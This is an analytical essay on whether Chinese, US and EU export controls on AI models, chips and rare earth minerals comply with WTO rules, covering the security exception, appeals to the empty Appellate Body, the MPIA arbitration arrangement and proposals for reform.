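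China's controls apply to models sold abroad when restricted technology moves out of the country. In *MOFCOM Spokesperson on Revising the Technology Export Catalogue*, a question-and-answer statement carried by iFeng (2026), China's Ministry of Commerce said that installing a restricted model overseas would count as an export. A bank in Jakarta could therefore use such a model through an API without anyone needing a licence, but the developer would need one to install it on the bank's own servers. If the developer ran the model on its own cloud in Indonesia, it could get an automatic licence. Websites, apps, software services and lightweight versions that run on a user's device would be outside the controls.

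Technology that is already public would also be exempt. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which is over the reported threshold, but it would qualify for the exemption because anyone can download it. Developers who publish restricted models in future would get automatic licences.

This lenient treatment of open models weakens the security argument for the other controls. A Chinese company could release a model to the whole world, including foreign armies, with an automatic licence, yet need discretionary approval to install the same model privately at a bank. If China answered that its outright bans cover the most dangerous technologies, the licences for large models would look more like a way to protect valuable technology than a way to keep it from foreign armies.

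Public consultation ended on 15 November. Until a final catalogue takes effect, exporters must register before they transfer ownership of a listed technology abroad, license it for use there, or let a foreign party acquire or take control of the technology's owner. The registration must include the recipient, destination, intended use and expected value. This requirement also applies to transfers that had begun but were unfinished on 16 October.

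### Which rules would these controls break?

China's mineral licences raise the same problem under GATT Article XI:1 as American chip licences, because officials can refuse them. A general ban is a clearer breach. China's ban on sales to the United States also conflicts with the most-favoured-nation rule if buyers elsewhere can get the same metals.

Less of WTO law applies to the AI proposal. *The Securitisation of Export Controls and the Multilateral Trading System* (Sun and Hu, 2024) points out that members are largely free to restrict technology exports, and risk a breach mainly when they do so by restricting goods or services. GATT could apply to model weights shipped on a drive, and to the solar equipment that the proposal also covers. Automatic licences would not breach Article XI:1 if officials issued them as quickly as MOFCOM promises. The registration duty would also be hard to challenge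 unless it delays exports or officials use it to block them.

In the AI proposal, MOFCOM promised extra help with some technology exports among members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, a body China proposed in 2025. For models that count as goods, a country outside the organisation could argue that China was attaching a condition to an advantage that Article I:1 requires it to give "unconditionally".

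When China joined the WTO, it also made promises that the United States did not. According to Sun and Hu, it is one of only 15 of the 164 members with specific commitments on export taxes. China therefore could not tax its rare earth exports, even at the same rate for every country. The 2012 ruling held that Article XX does not excuse a breach of China's promise. The ruling probably also rules out a security defence under Article XXI, which is likewise an exception to GATT's own obligations. Sun and Hu worry that countries with such commitments could lose a necessary way to protect their security.

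Licences are easier to defend because China's promise to use export licensing only where GATT justifies it leaves the security exception available. China also promised to allow time for comments before trade measures take effect, except for measures involving national security. The registration requirement took effect the day China announced it, so China might need that exception as well.

### Could China rely on the security exception?

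China's ban on supplying the American military fits the military supply clause better than almost anything in the American chip controls, because it is limited by who will use the goods and for what. China took a similar approach to Japan in June 2026, when MOFCOM (2026) listed 20 Japanese organisations that it said were helping to strengthen Japan's military, including the National Institute for Defense Studies. China would still need evidence about each organisation, but the dispute would be about military supply, which is what the clause covers.

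The case of the rare earth licences is less clear-cut. Magnets for missiles use dysprosium, and a licence application lets officials ask who the buyer is. But far more magnets go into civilian products, so China would struggle to justify delaying supplies to a carmaker with no military business.

The general ban on American buyers is much harder to defend, since it treats a maker of civilian lenses like a maker of missile sights. China weakened its case further when it reached a trade truce with Washington in November 2025 and suspended this ban but kept the one on military users. That suggests it saw military supply as the security problem and the wider ban as something it could trade. MOFCOM's *Announcement No. 72* (2025) suspended the ban in a single sentence and gave no reason. BIS also gave no reason when it extended its suspension of the ownership rule.

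China has made some of its other controls harder to defend by calling them retaliation. On 5 August 2026 it tightened controls on exports of drone-related dual-use items to the United States. *China's Countermeasures against Measures by the US FCC and Others* (2026), by the Japanese export control research centre CISTEC, describes this as a response to American restrictions on foreign drones, routers and other equipment, and to a ban on imports from 43 Chinese companies over alleged forced labour. China said the American measures went against what the two presidents had agreed and left it no choice but to respond.

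China might have defended a control on sales of drone parts to military buyers, because the parts have obvious military uses. An American ban on imports from Xinjiang is a weaker justification, because it does not make the parts more dangerous. Russia's transit restrictions survived a WTO challenge despite evidence of retaliation, but they were connected to an armed conflict, and China would have no such emergency. WTO rules also require a member to get permission before retaliating for another's breach, so China could face an additional claim if it called a control a countermeasure.

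China was more careful in June, when it barred dual-use exports to ten American companies. It cited national security and non-proliferation, according to Thomson Reuters' *China publishes decision adding 10 US entities to export control list*. But CISTEC's *China's Ban on Dual-Use Exports to US Companies* (2026) notes that the decision came two weeks after the Pentagon added Alibaba, Baidu and BYD to its list of Chinese military companies. Some of the ten companies were in defence and aerospace, which supports China's security justification, but others were in rare earths, where China has a commercial interest in slowing competitors' growth.

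### How consistent are the three governments?

China's legal theory is more consistent than its conduct. In the Russian transit case, China told the panel that governments must invoke the security exception in good faith and that panels should review their decisions with extreme caution. It can apply that test to both American chips and Chinese minerals. But its complaint over chips, as Jaffe recounts, accuses the United States of a "disguised restriction on trade" and of forcing other countries to follow US controls. China's October 2025 rule would have forced foreign magnet makers to follow Chinese controls in much the same way.

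China also complains that the United States restricts civilian goods to keep its technological lead, but China's own catalogue would ban exports of technology for making perovskite solar cells, a field in which Chinese companies lead. MOFCOM cites solar power's growing use in defence and space. Cui Fan, a professor in Beijing, told Global Times that the catalogue protects China's "economic and technological rights and interests". He was not speaking for the government, but an opposing lawyer could quote him to argue that the ban serves economic aims.

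China may be moving closer to restricting imports on national security grounds, a practice it has challenged. In August 2026 it opened its first national security investigation into foreign trade, covering printers and copiers. It had earlier won a panel ruling against American metal tariffs that followed a similar investigation. The new investigation does not itself restrict imports, so China has not yet contradicted its position.

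The United States has argued for decades, with little change, that each government decides for itself what its security requires. By that reasoning, a US complaint about China's gallium controls would fail as soon as China invoked Article XXI, though the United States could still bring a non-violation claim. Challenging China's controls on foreign-made goods would also be awkward while the United States defends its own foreign direct product rule.

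The EU has changed its position on security disputes. Sun and Hu quote a European ambassador in the GATT years who said that resolving such disputes was not GATT's job. By the time of the Russian case, the EU wanted panels to exclude purely economic interests and minor security interests and, when assessing good faith, to weigh how much a measure helped security against how much it restricted trade. That position makes the EU the best placed of the three to challenge China's minerals controls. But the same test, which would be stricter than the one Russia passed, would also apply to Dutch limits on chipmaking machines.

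### Has mutual exposure kept these cases from a ruling?

Neither China nor the United States has pursued a case over security controls on chips or minerals through to a ruling. Each would risk setting a precedent that could be used against it. If China persuaded a panel that the military supply clause requires evidence about individual buyers, its own rare earth licences would have to meet the same standard. If China lost, the United States would have a ruling in favour of broad technology controls.

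Sun and Hu describe a long-standing "diplomatic understanding" under which governments usually settled security disputes through talks. In their example, the 2014 rare earths case, China said its restrictions served national security but never invoked Article XXI. Jaffe similarly thinks that governments and trade experts have deliberately left the status of export controls vague. Both accounts fit mutual exposure, but they are scholars' interpretations and do not show why China has not asked for a panel on chips.

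China could have asked for that panel as early as February 2023, five months before it announced export licensing for gallium and germanium. A wish to protect those controls therefore does not easily explain the first months of delay, although China already had other security measures to protect.

The WTO's broken appeal system is another possible reason, since the United States could block a ruling by appealing it. Yet China requested a panel on American clean-energy subsidies in 2024, when the United States could have blocked that ruling too. This suggests that security cases differ in some way, but it does not prove that the difference is China's exposure to similar claims, because China also subsidises its own industries and sued anyway.

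Exposure explains even less about the United States, which had largely stopped using the WTO dispute system before China restricted gallium. It filed no new WTO complaint against any country in the five years after July 2019.

Bargaining has also worked faster than litigation for both governments. The ownership rule was in force for about six weeks before Washington suspended it in exchange for Chinese concessions, while a panel would have taken a year or more. Fitzgerald (2026) reports in *China extends pause on rare earth export curbs for two months* that both sides formalised the latest extension of their truce before an expected meeting between Trump and Xi. Mutual exposure probably adds to China's caution, though this is an inference from its interests. The speed of bargaining would be reason enough for China not to take the chip case further.

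## What happens after a ruling against a security measure

If China took the chip case to a panel and won, the United States could block the ruling by appealing it to the Appellate Body, which has no judges. It did this with all five security cases it lost in December 2022. But China, Japan and the EU have agreed on a substitute for the Appellate Body, so a ruling against one of their export controls could become binding if another participant brought the case. The United States wants to stop panels from reviewing security measures. It has also persuaded some trading partners to promise to follow its controls.

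### Appeals into the void

After losing, the US government kept its steel and aluminum tariffs and its Hong Kong labeling rule, and appealed in January 2023. The appeals remain pending indefinitely because there are no judges to hear them, so the United States never faced a deadline to comply, and the winning governments could not ask for permission to retaliate. In 2025 President Trump raised the tariffs on both metals to 50% for most countries.

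Trade lawyers call this an appeal "into the void". Maruyama and Wolff (2023), in *Saving the WTO from the national security exception*, counted 15 such appeals by January 2023. Both are former general counsels of the US trade office, and Wolff was also a deputy head of the WTO.

The United States also uses such appeals in cases that are not mainly about security. In 2024, China challenged American tax credits for electric cars and renewable energy, arguing that they discriminated against Chinese goods. According to USTR's *Certain Tax Credits Under the Inflation Reduction Act*, the United States agreed to consultations but reserved the right to argue that some of the issues concerned national security. The United States lost before a panel and appealed in February 2026. South Centre's *IRA Panel Ruling and the Crisis of WTO Reform* (2026) cites the case as evidence that members can keep prohibited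 measures in place "without meaningful consequence".

In September 2026 the United States blocked the selection of new Appellate Body judges for the 100th time, according to Law360's *US Blocks WTO Appellate Body Selection For 100th Time*. It blocked the selection again on 24 November, although 132 members supported the proposal. According to the WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026), the United States said it did so because the Appellate Body had created rights and obligations that members never agreed to. The United States said it had identified 56 examples from 2000 to 2019.

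Governments still sue the United States. At the same November meeting, Brazil requested a panel on American duties of 25% and 12.5%. A favourable report can help a government negotiate even if members never adopt it. China and Türkiye, for example, have repeatedly asked members to delay considering a July 2026 report on Turkish measures against Chinese cars while the two governments look for a settlement.

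### Why American courts will not enforce a ruling

Congress ruled out enforcement by American courts when it approved WTO membership in 1994. Under the Uruguay Round Agreements Act, a WTO rule has no effect if it conflicts with a US law, and only the federal government can sue over a breach of the WTO agreements. Nvidia or a Chinese customer therefore could not ask an American judge to strike down a licence requirement for breaching GATT Article XI:1.

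Corus Staal, a Dutch steelmaker, argued that the Commerce Department's method of calculating anti-dumping duties conflicted with WTO rulings. In 2005 a federal appeals court held that those rulings did not bind American courts, and that the political branches had to decide whether to comply.

BIS could change most of the chip controls without Congress, so the president could comply with a ruling quite easily if he wanted to. But he would face strong political resistance. Maruyama and Wolff recall that sovereignty dominated the 1994 debate in Congress, and that President Clinton accepted a plan under which Americans would review adverse rulings and the United States might withdraw from the WTO after three improper ones. Congress never set up that review.

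European courts also generally refuse to strike down EU laws for breaching WTO rules. Compliance with even a binding ruling therefore depends on the losing government's willingness or on how much economic harm retaliation would cause it.

### Where a ruling could bind

In 2020 a group of WTO members created the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement (MPIA) under a WTO rule that lets governments settle disputes by arbitration. A party that wants to appeal asks the panel to suspend its work shortly before its report comes out. Three arbitrators, drawn at random from a pool of ten, hear the appeal and aim to decide it within 90 days. Their award is final without a vote by the members, and the winner can seek permission to retaliate if the loser does not comply.

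The arrangement has produced rulings against participants. Colombia lost to the EU over frozen fries in 2022 and said it would comply. In 2025 arbitrators ruled against China over court orders that stopped patent owners from suing abroad. Neither case involved security, but the arrangement does not exclude security disputes.

MPIA members' *Supporting the Rules-Based Multilateral Trading System* (2026) lists 34 participants in March 2026, or 61 counting the EU's 27 countries separately. Cambodia joined in September, bringing the total to 62 WTO members with 60.4% of world trade, according to The Brussels Times' *EU welcomes Cambodia to WTO arbitration scheme* (2026). The United States, India, South Korea, Taiwan, Indonesia and Thailand have not joined.

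| Possible case | Are both sides in the MPIA? | Could the loser block the ruling? |
|---|---|---|
| China against the United States over chips | No | Yes |
| Brazil or Malaysia against the United States over the November 2026 rule | No | Yes |
| United States against China over minerals | No | Yes |
| South Korea against Japan over chipmaking materials | No | Yes |
| China against Japan or the EU over chipmaking equipment | Yes | No |
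| EU or Japan against China over rare earths | Yes | No |

China could get a final ruling on the Dutch or Japanese equipment controls. If the defending government relied on the military supply clause, the ruling could be the first on that clause. The ruling would not bind the United States, but a later panel on the US chip controls would probably consider its reasoning.

Japan might then have to choose between relaxing a rule it had adopted after talks with Washington and accepting Chinese retaliation. China might be able to retaliate by restricting exports instead of imposing tariffs, because a winning government may ask to suspend "concessions or other obligations", which could include the ban on export restrictions. Arbitrators check the amount of retaliation but not the choice of goods. If they valued China's loss at $100 million a year, China could in principle withhold $100 million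 of rare earths, which might harm Japanese industry far more than tariffs on $100 million of cars.

But the EU or Japan could use the same arrangement against China's mineral licences.

### Retaliation without permission

Large economies sometimes retaliate without the permission WTO rules require. In 2018 the EU put duties on American products, including whiskey and motorcycles, in response to US metal tariffs. It justified this by calling the tariffs a safeguard, since WTO rules let countries respond to some safeguards without first winning a case. Maruyama and Wolff say this gave the retaliation only a "transparent veneer" of legality. China tried to defend its own duties with the same argument and failed.

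The EU created another basis for retaliation in 2021, when it amended its Enforcement Regulation. If the EU wins before a panel, and the losing country appeals to the WTO's non-functioning Appellate Body and refuses arbitration, the European Commission can now restrict that country's trade in goods and services and suspend some intellectual property obligations.

Indonesia was an early candidate for such measures. In 2022 a panel found that its ban on nickel ore exports breached Article XI:1, and Indonesia appealed. The Commission began consulting companies about countermeasures in July 2023 but had imposed none when the EU and Indonesia concluded talks on a trade agreement in 2025. The law may have helped the EU in those talks, though the EU had many other things to offer Indonesia.

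The EU justifies the regulation under general international law, which lets a state respond proportionately to another's breach. WTO members, however, agreed to use the WTO's procedures instead, and a panel report that members have not adopted does not finally establish a breach. The EU's position is fairer than the alternative, under which a government could avoid all consequences by refusing every available appeal. But it is hard to reconcile with the rule that members need permission to retaliate.

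The regulation would help the EU against an American chip rule only after the EU won a case. Maruyama and Wolff think China is already retaliating against the American technology controls, without waiting for a ruling or saying that it is doing so.

### The American proposals

In December 2024, the outgoing Biden administration proposed that WTO members adopt an official interpretation making the security exception entirely self-judging. A panel could then only note that a government had invoked the exception. IELP Blog's *The U.S. Proposal on How to Handle Disputes on Essential Security Measures* (2024) quotes the proposal's main terms.

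The affected country would still have a remedy through a "non-violation" claim, which the United States has long preferred for security disputes. The affected country would agree not to challenge the security defence. In return, the government using the exception would not contest that it had taken away benefits the affected country expected, as long as that country had not already retaliated. Arbitrators would calculate the loss, and the affected country could raise tariffs by an equivalent amount.

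For chips, this would mean that China drops its argument that the controls are unlawful, and the United States accepts some Chinese tariffs in exchange for keeping them. China would then not have to prove an ordinary non-violation claim. Proving one might be hard, because China would need to identify an American promise that led it to expect a steady supply of processors, and tariff commitments mostly concern access to import markets.

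The blog asks how members would make these guidelines binding and whether the United States, which often cites security, was ready for the arbitrations that might follow. The official interpretation would also need the support of three quarters of the membership. Members may not use an interpretation to bypass the treaty's amendment procedure, and one that reversed every panel ruling on the issue would look much like an amendment.

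Kho and colleagues object more broadly because they expect other governments to adopt the American view and justify any measure they like, until WTO rules no longer matter. The offer of compensation partly answers this, since a government that uses the exception would have to give something up in return. Without compensation, the objection would be very hard to answer.

The United States has a good point about timing. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *WTO Reform Should Include Clarification of National Security Exception, U.S. Says* reports US Ambassador Pagán's complaint that the 2022 rulings might stop a country from protecting itself until "after irreparable damage is done". Export controls are often meant to prevent a crisis, so a test that requires relations to be near breakdown can allow them too late. But this objection is mainly to how panels read the emergency clause. The military supply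 clause already allows controls in peacetime, and a narrower reform could clarify when it covers dual-use goods.

The Trump administration's *On WTO Reform* (2025) listed the security exception for reform, alongside the most-favoured-nation rule. In March 2026 the administration again called for an official interpretation, in a passage that does not mention non-violation claims or compensation. IELP Blog's *The Trump and Biden Administrations' Proposals on the WTO Security Exceptions* (2026) reproduces the passage and asks whether the earlier offer still stands. If it does not, a panel hearing a complaint from a country cut off from American chips would do no more than note that the United States had cited security.

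The March paper also calls litigation over security "futile", because no government would withdraw a measure it considered essential. Nobody has really tested this claim. WTO members have adopted only one report on the security exception, in a case Russia won, and the governments that lost other cases all appealed to a court that could not hear them. The United States cannot fairly treat those cases as proof that binding rulings fail, since it keeps the appeal court empty. Still, the paper's claim is a reasonable prediction of American conduct, given the US refusal to change the metal tariffs.

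### No agreement in Yaoundé

The Yaoundé conference opened a few days after the March paper came out. Ministers did not approve a work programme on WTO reform or issue an overall declaration, according to IEP@BU's *What the Failed WTO Meeting in Yaoundé Revealed About its Future*. They therefore left the security exception unchanged.

Talks have since continued in Geneva on decision-making, the WTO's foundations, development and fair competition. None of these four tracks is devoted to security. WTO (2026) reported more substantive discussions in October, but Trade β Blog's *WTO REFORM* (2026) judged the prospects of agreement poor.

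In separate talks on dispute settlement on 27 October, members considered making panel reports final, which would end appeals into the void. However, the United States would have to agree, and it would give up its easiest way to block rulings on its chip controls and tariffs. Trade β Blog's *TIMELINE* (2026), updated in September, found no reported progress towards agreement on dispute settlement since December 2024.

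The dispute over the security exception and the loss of the appeal court also make each other harder to resolve. Kho and colleagues report that in 2023 the United States made acceptance of a self-judging security exception a condition for supporting dispute settlement reform. Most other members reject such an exception, but they would have to accept it to get the appeal court back.

### A right to rebalance

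Maruyama and Wolff propose a compromise that resembles the 2024 American proposal but would work faster. Under it, panels would not review security defences, but any member whose trade suffered would have an automatic right to respond.

In the simplest version, a government would notify the WTO of its security measure and negotiate compensation, such as lower tariffs on other goods. If the talks produced no agreement within a short period, perhaps 60 days, the affected country could restrict an equivalent amount of trade with the first country without asking permission. The first government could complain only that the response was too large.

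They also describe a version in which a panel would assess the damage first, with a preliminary decision due in 60 days. Members could start by joining a voluntary arrangement like the MPIA, which would not require changing the treaty. They reject the simpler idea of letting countries opt out of security disputes, because injured countries might then retaliate without limit.

One proposal would bring retaliation sooner, on the grounds that an ordinary WTO case can take three to five years and ends in retaliation anyway if the loser refuses to comply. Governments would then face consequences for dubious security claims while the measures were still new. Panels would also avoid appearing to approve conduct such as Russia's treatment of Ukraine.

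The drafting history gives the plan some support. In January 1948, a working party said that security measures taken in wartime or another emergency could be entirely lawful but still damage other members' benefits, and that those members should be able to complain about the damage. This is good evidence for a right to compensation, but it does not show that each government may decide for itself whether there is an emergency.

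The plan's biggest weakness is that it treats honest and dishonest security claims alike. If a country restricted trade with an invader, the invader would automatically gain the right to restrict an equal amount of trade in return. Panels can at least roughly distinguish such a case from a steel tariff on an ally, but the plan would stop them from doing so.

Retaliation would favour large economies. The EU can threaten enough American exports to put pressure on the United States, but Malaysia would probably hurt its own companies more than American ones. Past retaliation against American metal tariffs suggests that the effects are mixed even for large economies. The United States did not abandon the tariffs, although in 2021 the EU obtained duty-free quotas for its steel and aluminium in a deal that also suspended its retaliation.

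Export controls fit the plan less well than import tariffs do. Suppose the United States refused to sell China $10 billion of chips a year, and China responded by blocking $10 billion of other American goods. American companies would lose $20 billion of sales, and China would still not get the chips.

China might prefer to withhold minerals and call that a security measure too. The United States could then claim its own right to respond, and the two governments could keep retaliating lawfully for as long as they wanted. A limit on the size of each response would help, but only if both sides accepted the arbitrators' figures. For chips, that limit might be the plan's main benefit, since China and the United States already restrict each other's supplies without such a limit.

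### Self-judging clauses in other treaties

The United States has obtained the security exception it wants in some smaller agreements. Article 32.2 of the US-Mexico-Canada Agreement lets each country apply measures "that it considers necessary" to protect "its own essential security interests". Unlike GATT, it does not list circumstances that a tribunal could check. The US agreements with Peru and South Korea each have a footnote requiring a tribunal to find that the exception applies if a government invokes it.

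The March 2026 paper cites such agreements as evidence that many governments share the American understanding of the WTO exception. They are better evidence against that understanding, because they show the wording negotiators use when they want to prevent review. The United States could reply that the newer wording only makes an old understanding explicit. But Peru and South Korea could not agree to that understanding on China's behalf, and the drafters of GATT kept the list of circumstances in which the exception applies.

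Other countries have broadened the exception without removing the list. The Regional Comprehensive Economic Partnership, whose 15 members include China, Japan and South Korea, adds the protection of critical public infrastructure and covers national emergencies as well as international ones. This wording might make a security defence easier in a dispute under the agreement, but it does not change what China or Japan must prove at the WTO.

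### Promises to follow American export controls

Recent American trade agreements address export controls more directly. In October 2025, the United States signed agreements with Malaysia and Cambodia that commit both countries to align with American export controls and to keep their companies from undermining those controls. In a joint statement in August 2025, the EU said it planned to buy at least $40 billion of American AI chips and to work with Washington on matching security requirements, so that the technology would not leak to "destinations of concern". The EU stated only an intention, which leaves it more freedom than Malaysia and Cambodia have.

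These deals help the United States because a partner's customs officers can stop shipments that BIS would struggle to find. Washington can also threaten higher tariffs, without waiting for a tribunal, if a partner does not cooperate.

But the deals do not reduce China's rights at the WTO, since China did not agree to them. If Malaysia began refusing licences for chip exports to China, it would need its own defence under Article XXI. The exception protects a government's own essential security interests, and getting lower American tariffs is not one of them. Malaysia could argue that it did not want to supply a foreign army, which might be plausible for a sale to a military laboratory. A ban on sales to ordinary Chinese companies would be much harder to defend, because Malaysia has no military rivalry with China comparable to that of the United States.

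Malaysia and Cambodia are also in the MPIA, so China could win a binding ruling against either country for copying the American controls. The United States could still block a ruling against the original controls by appealing to the WTO's Appellate Body, which has no members to hear the case.
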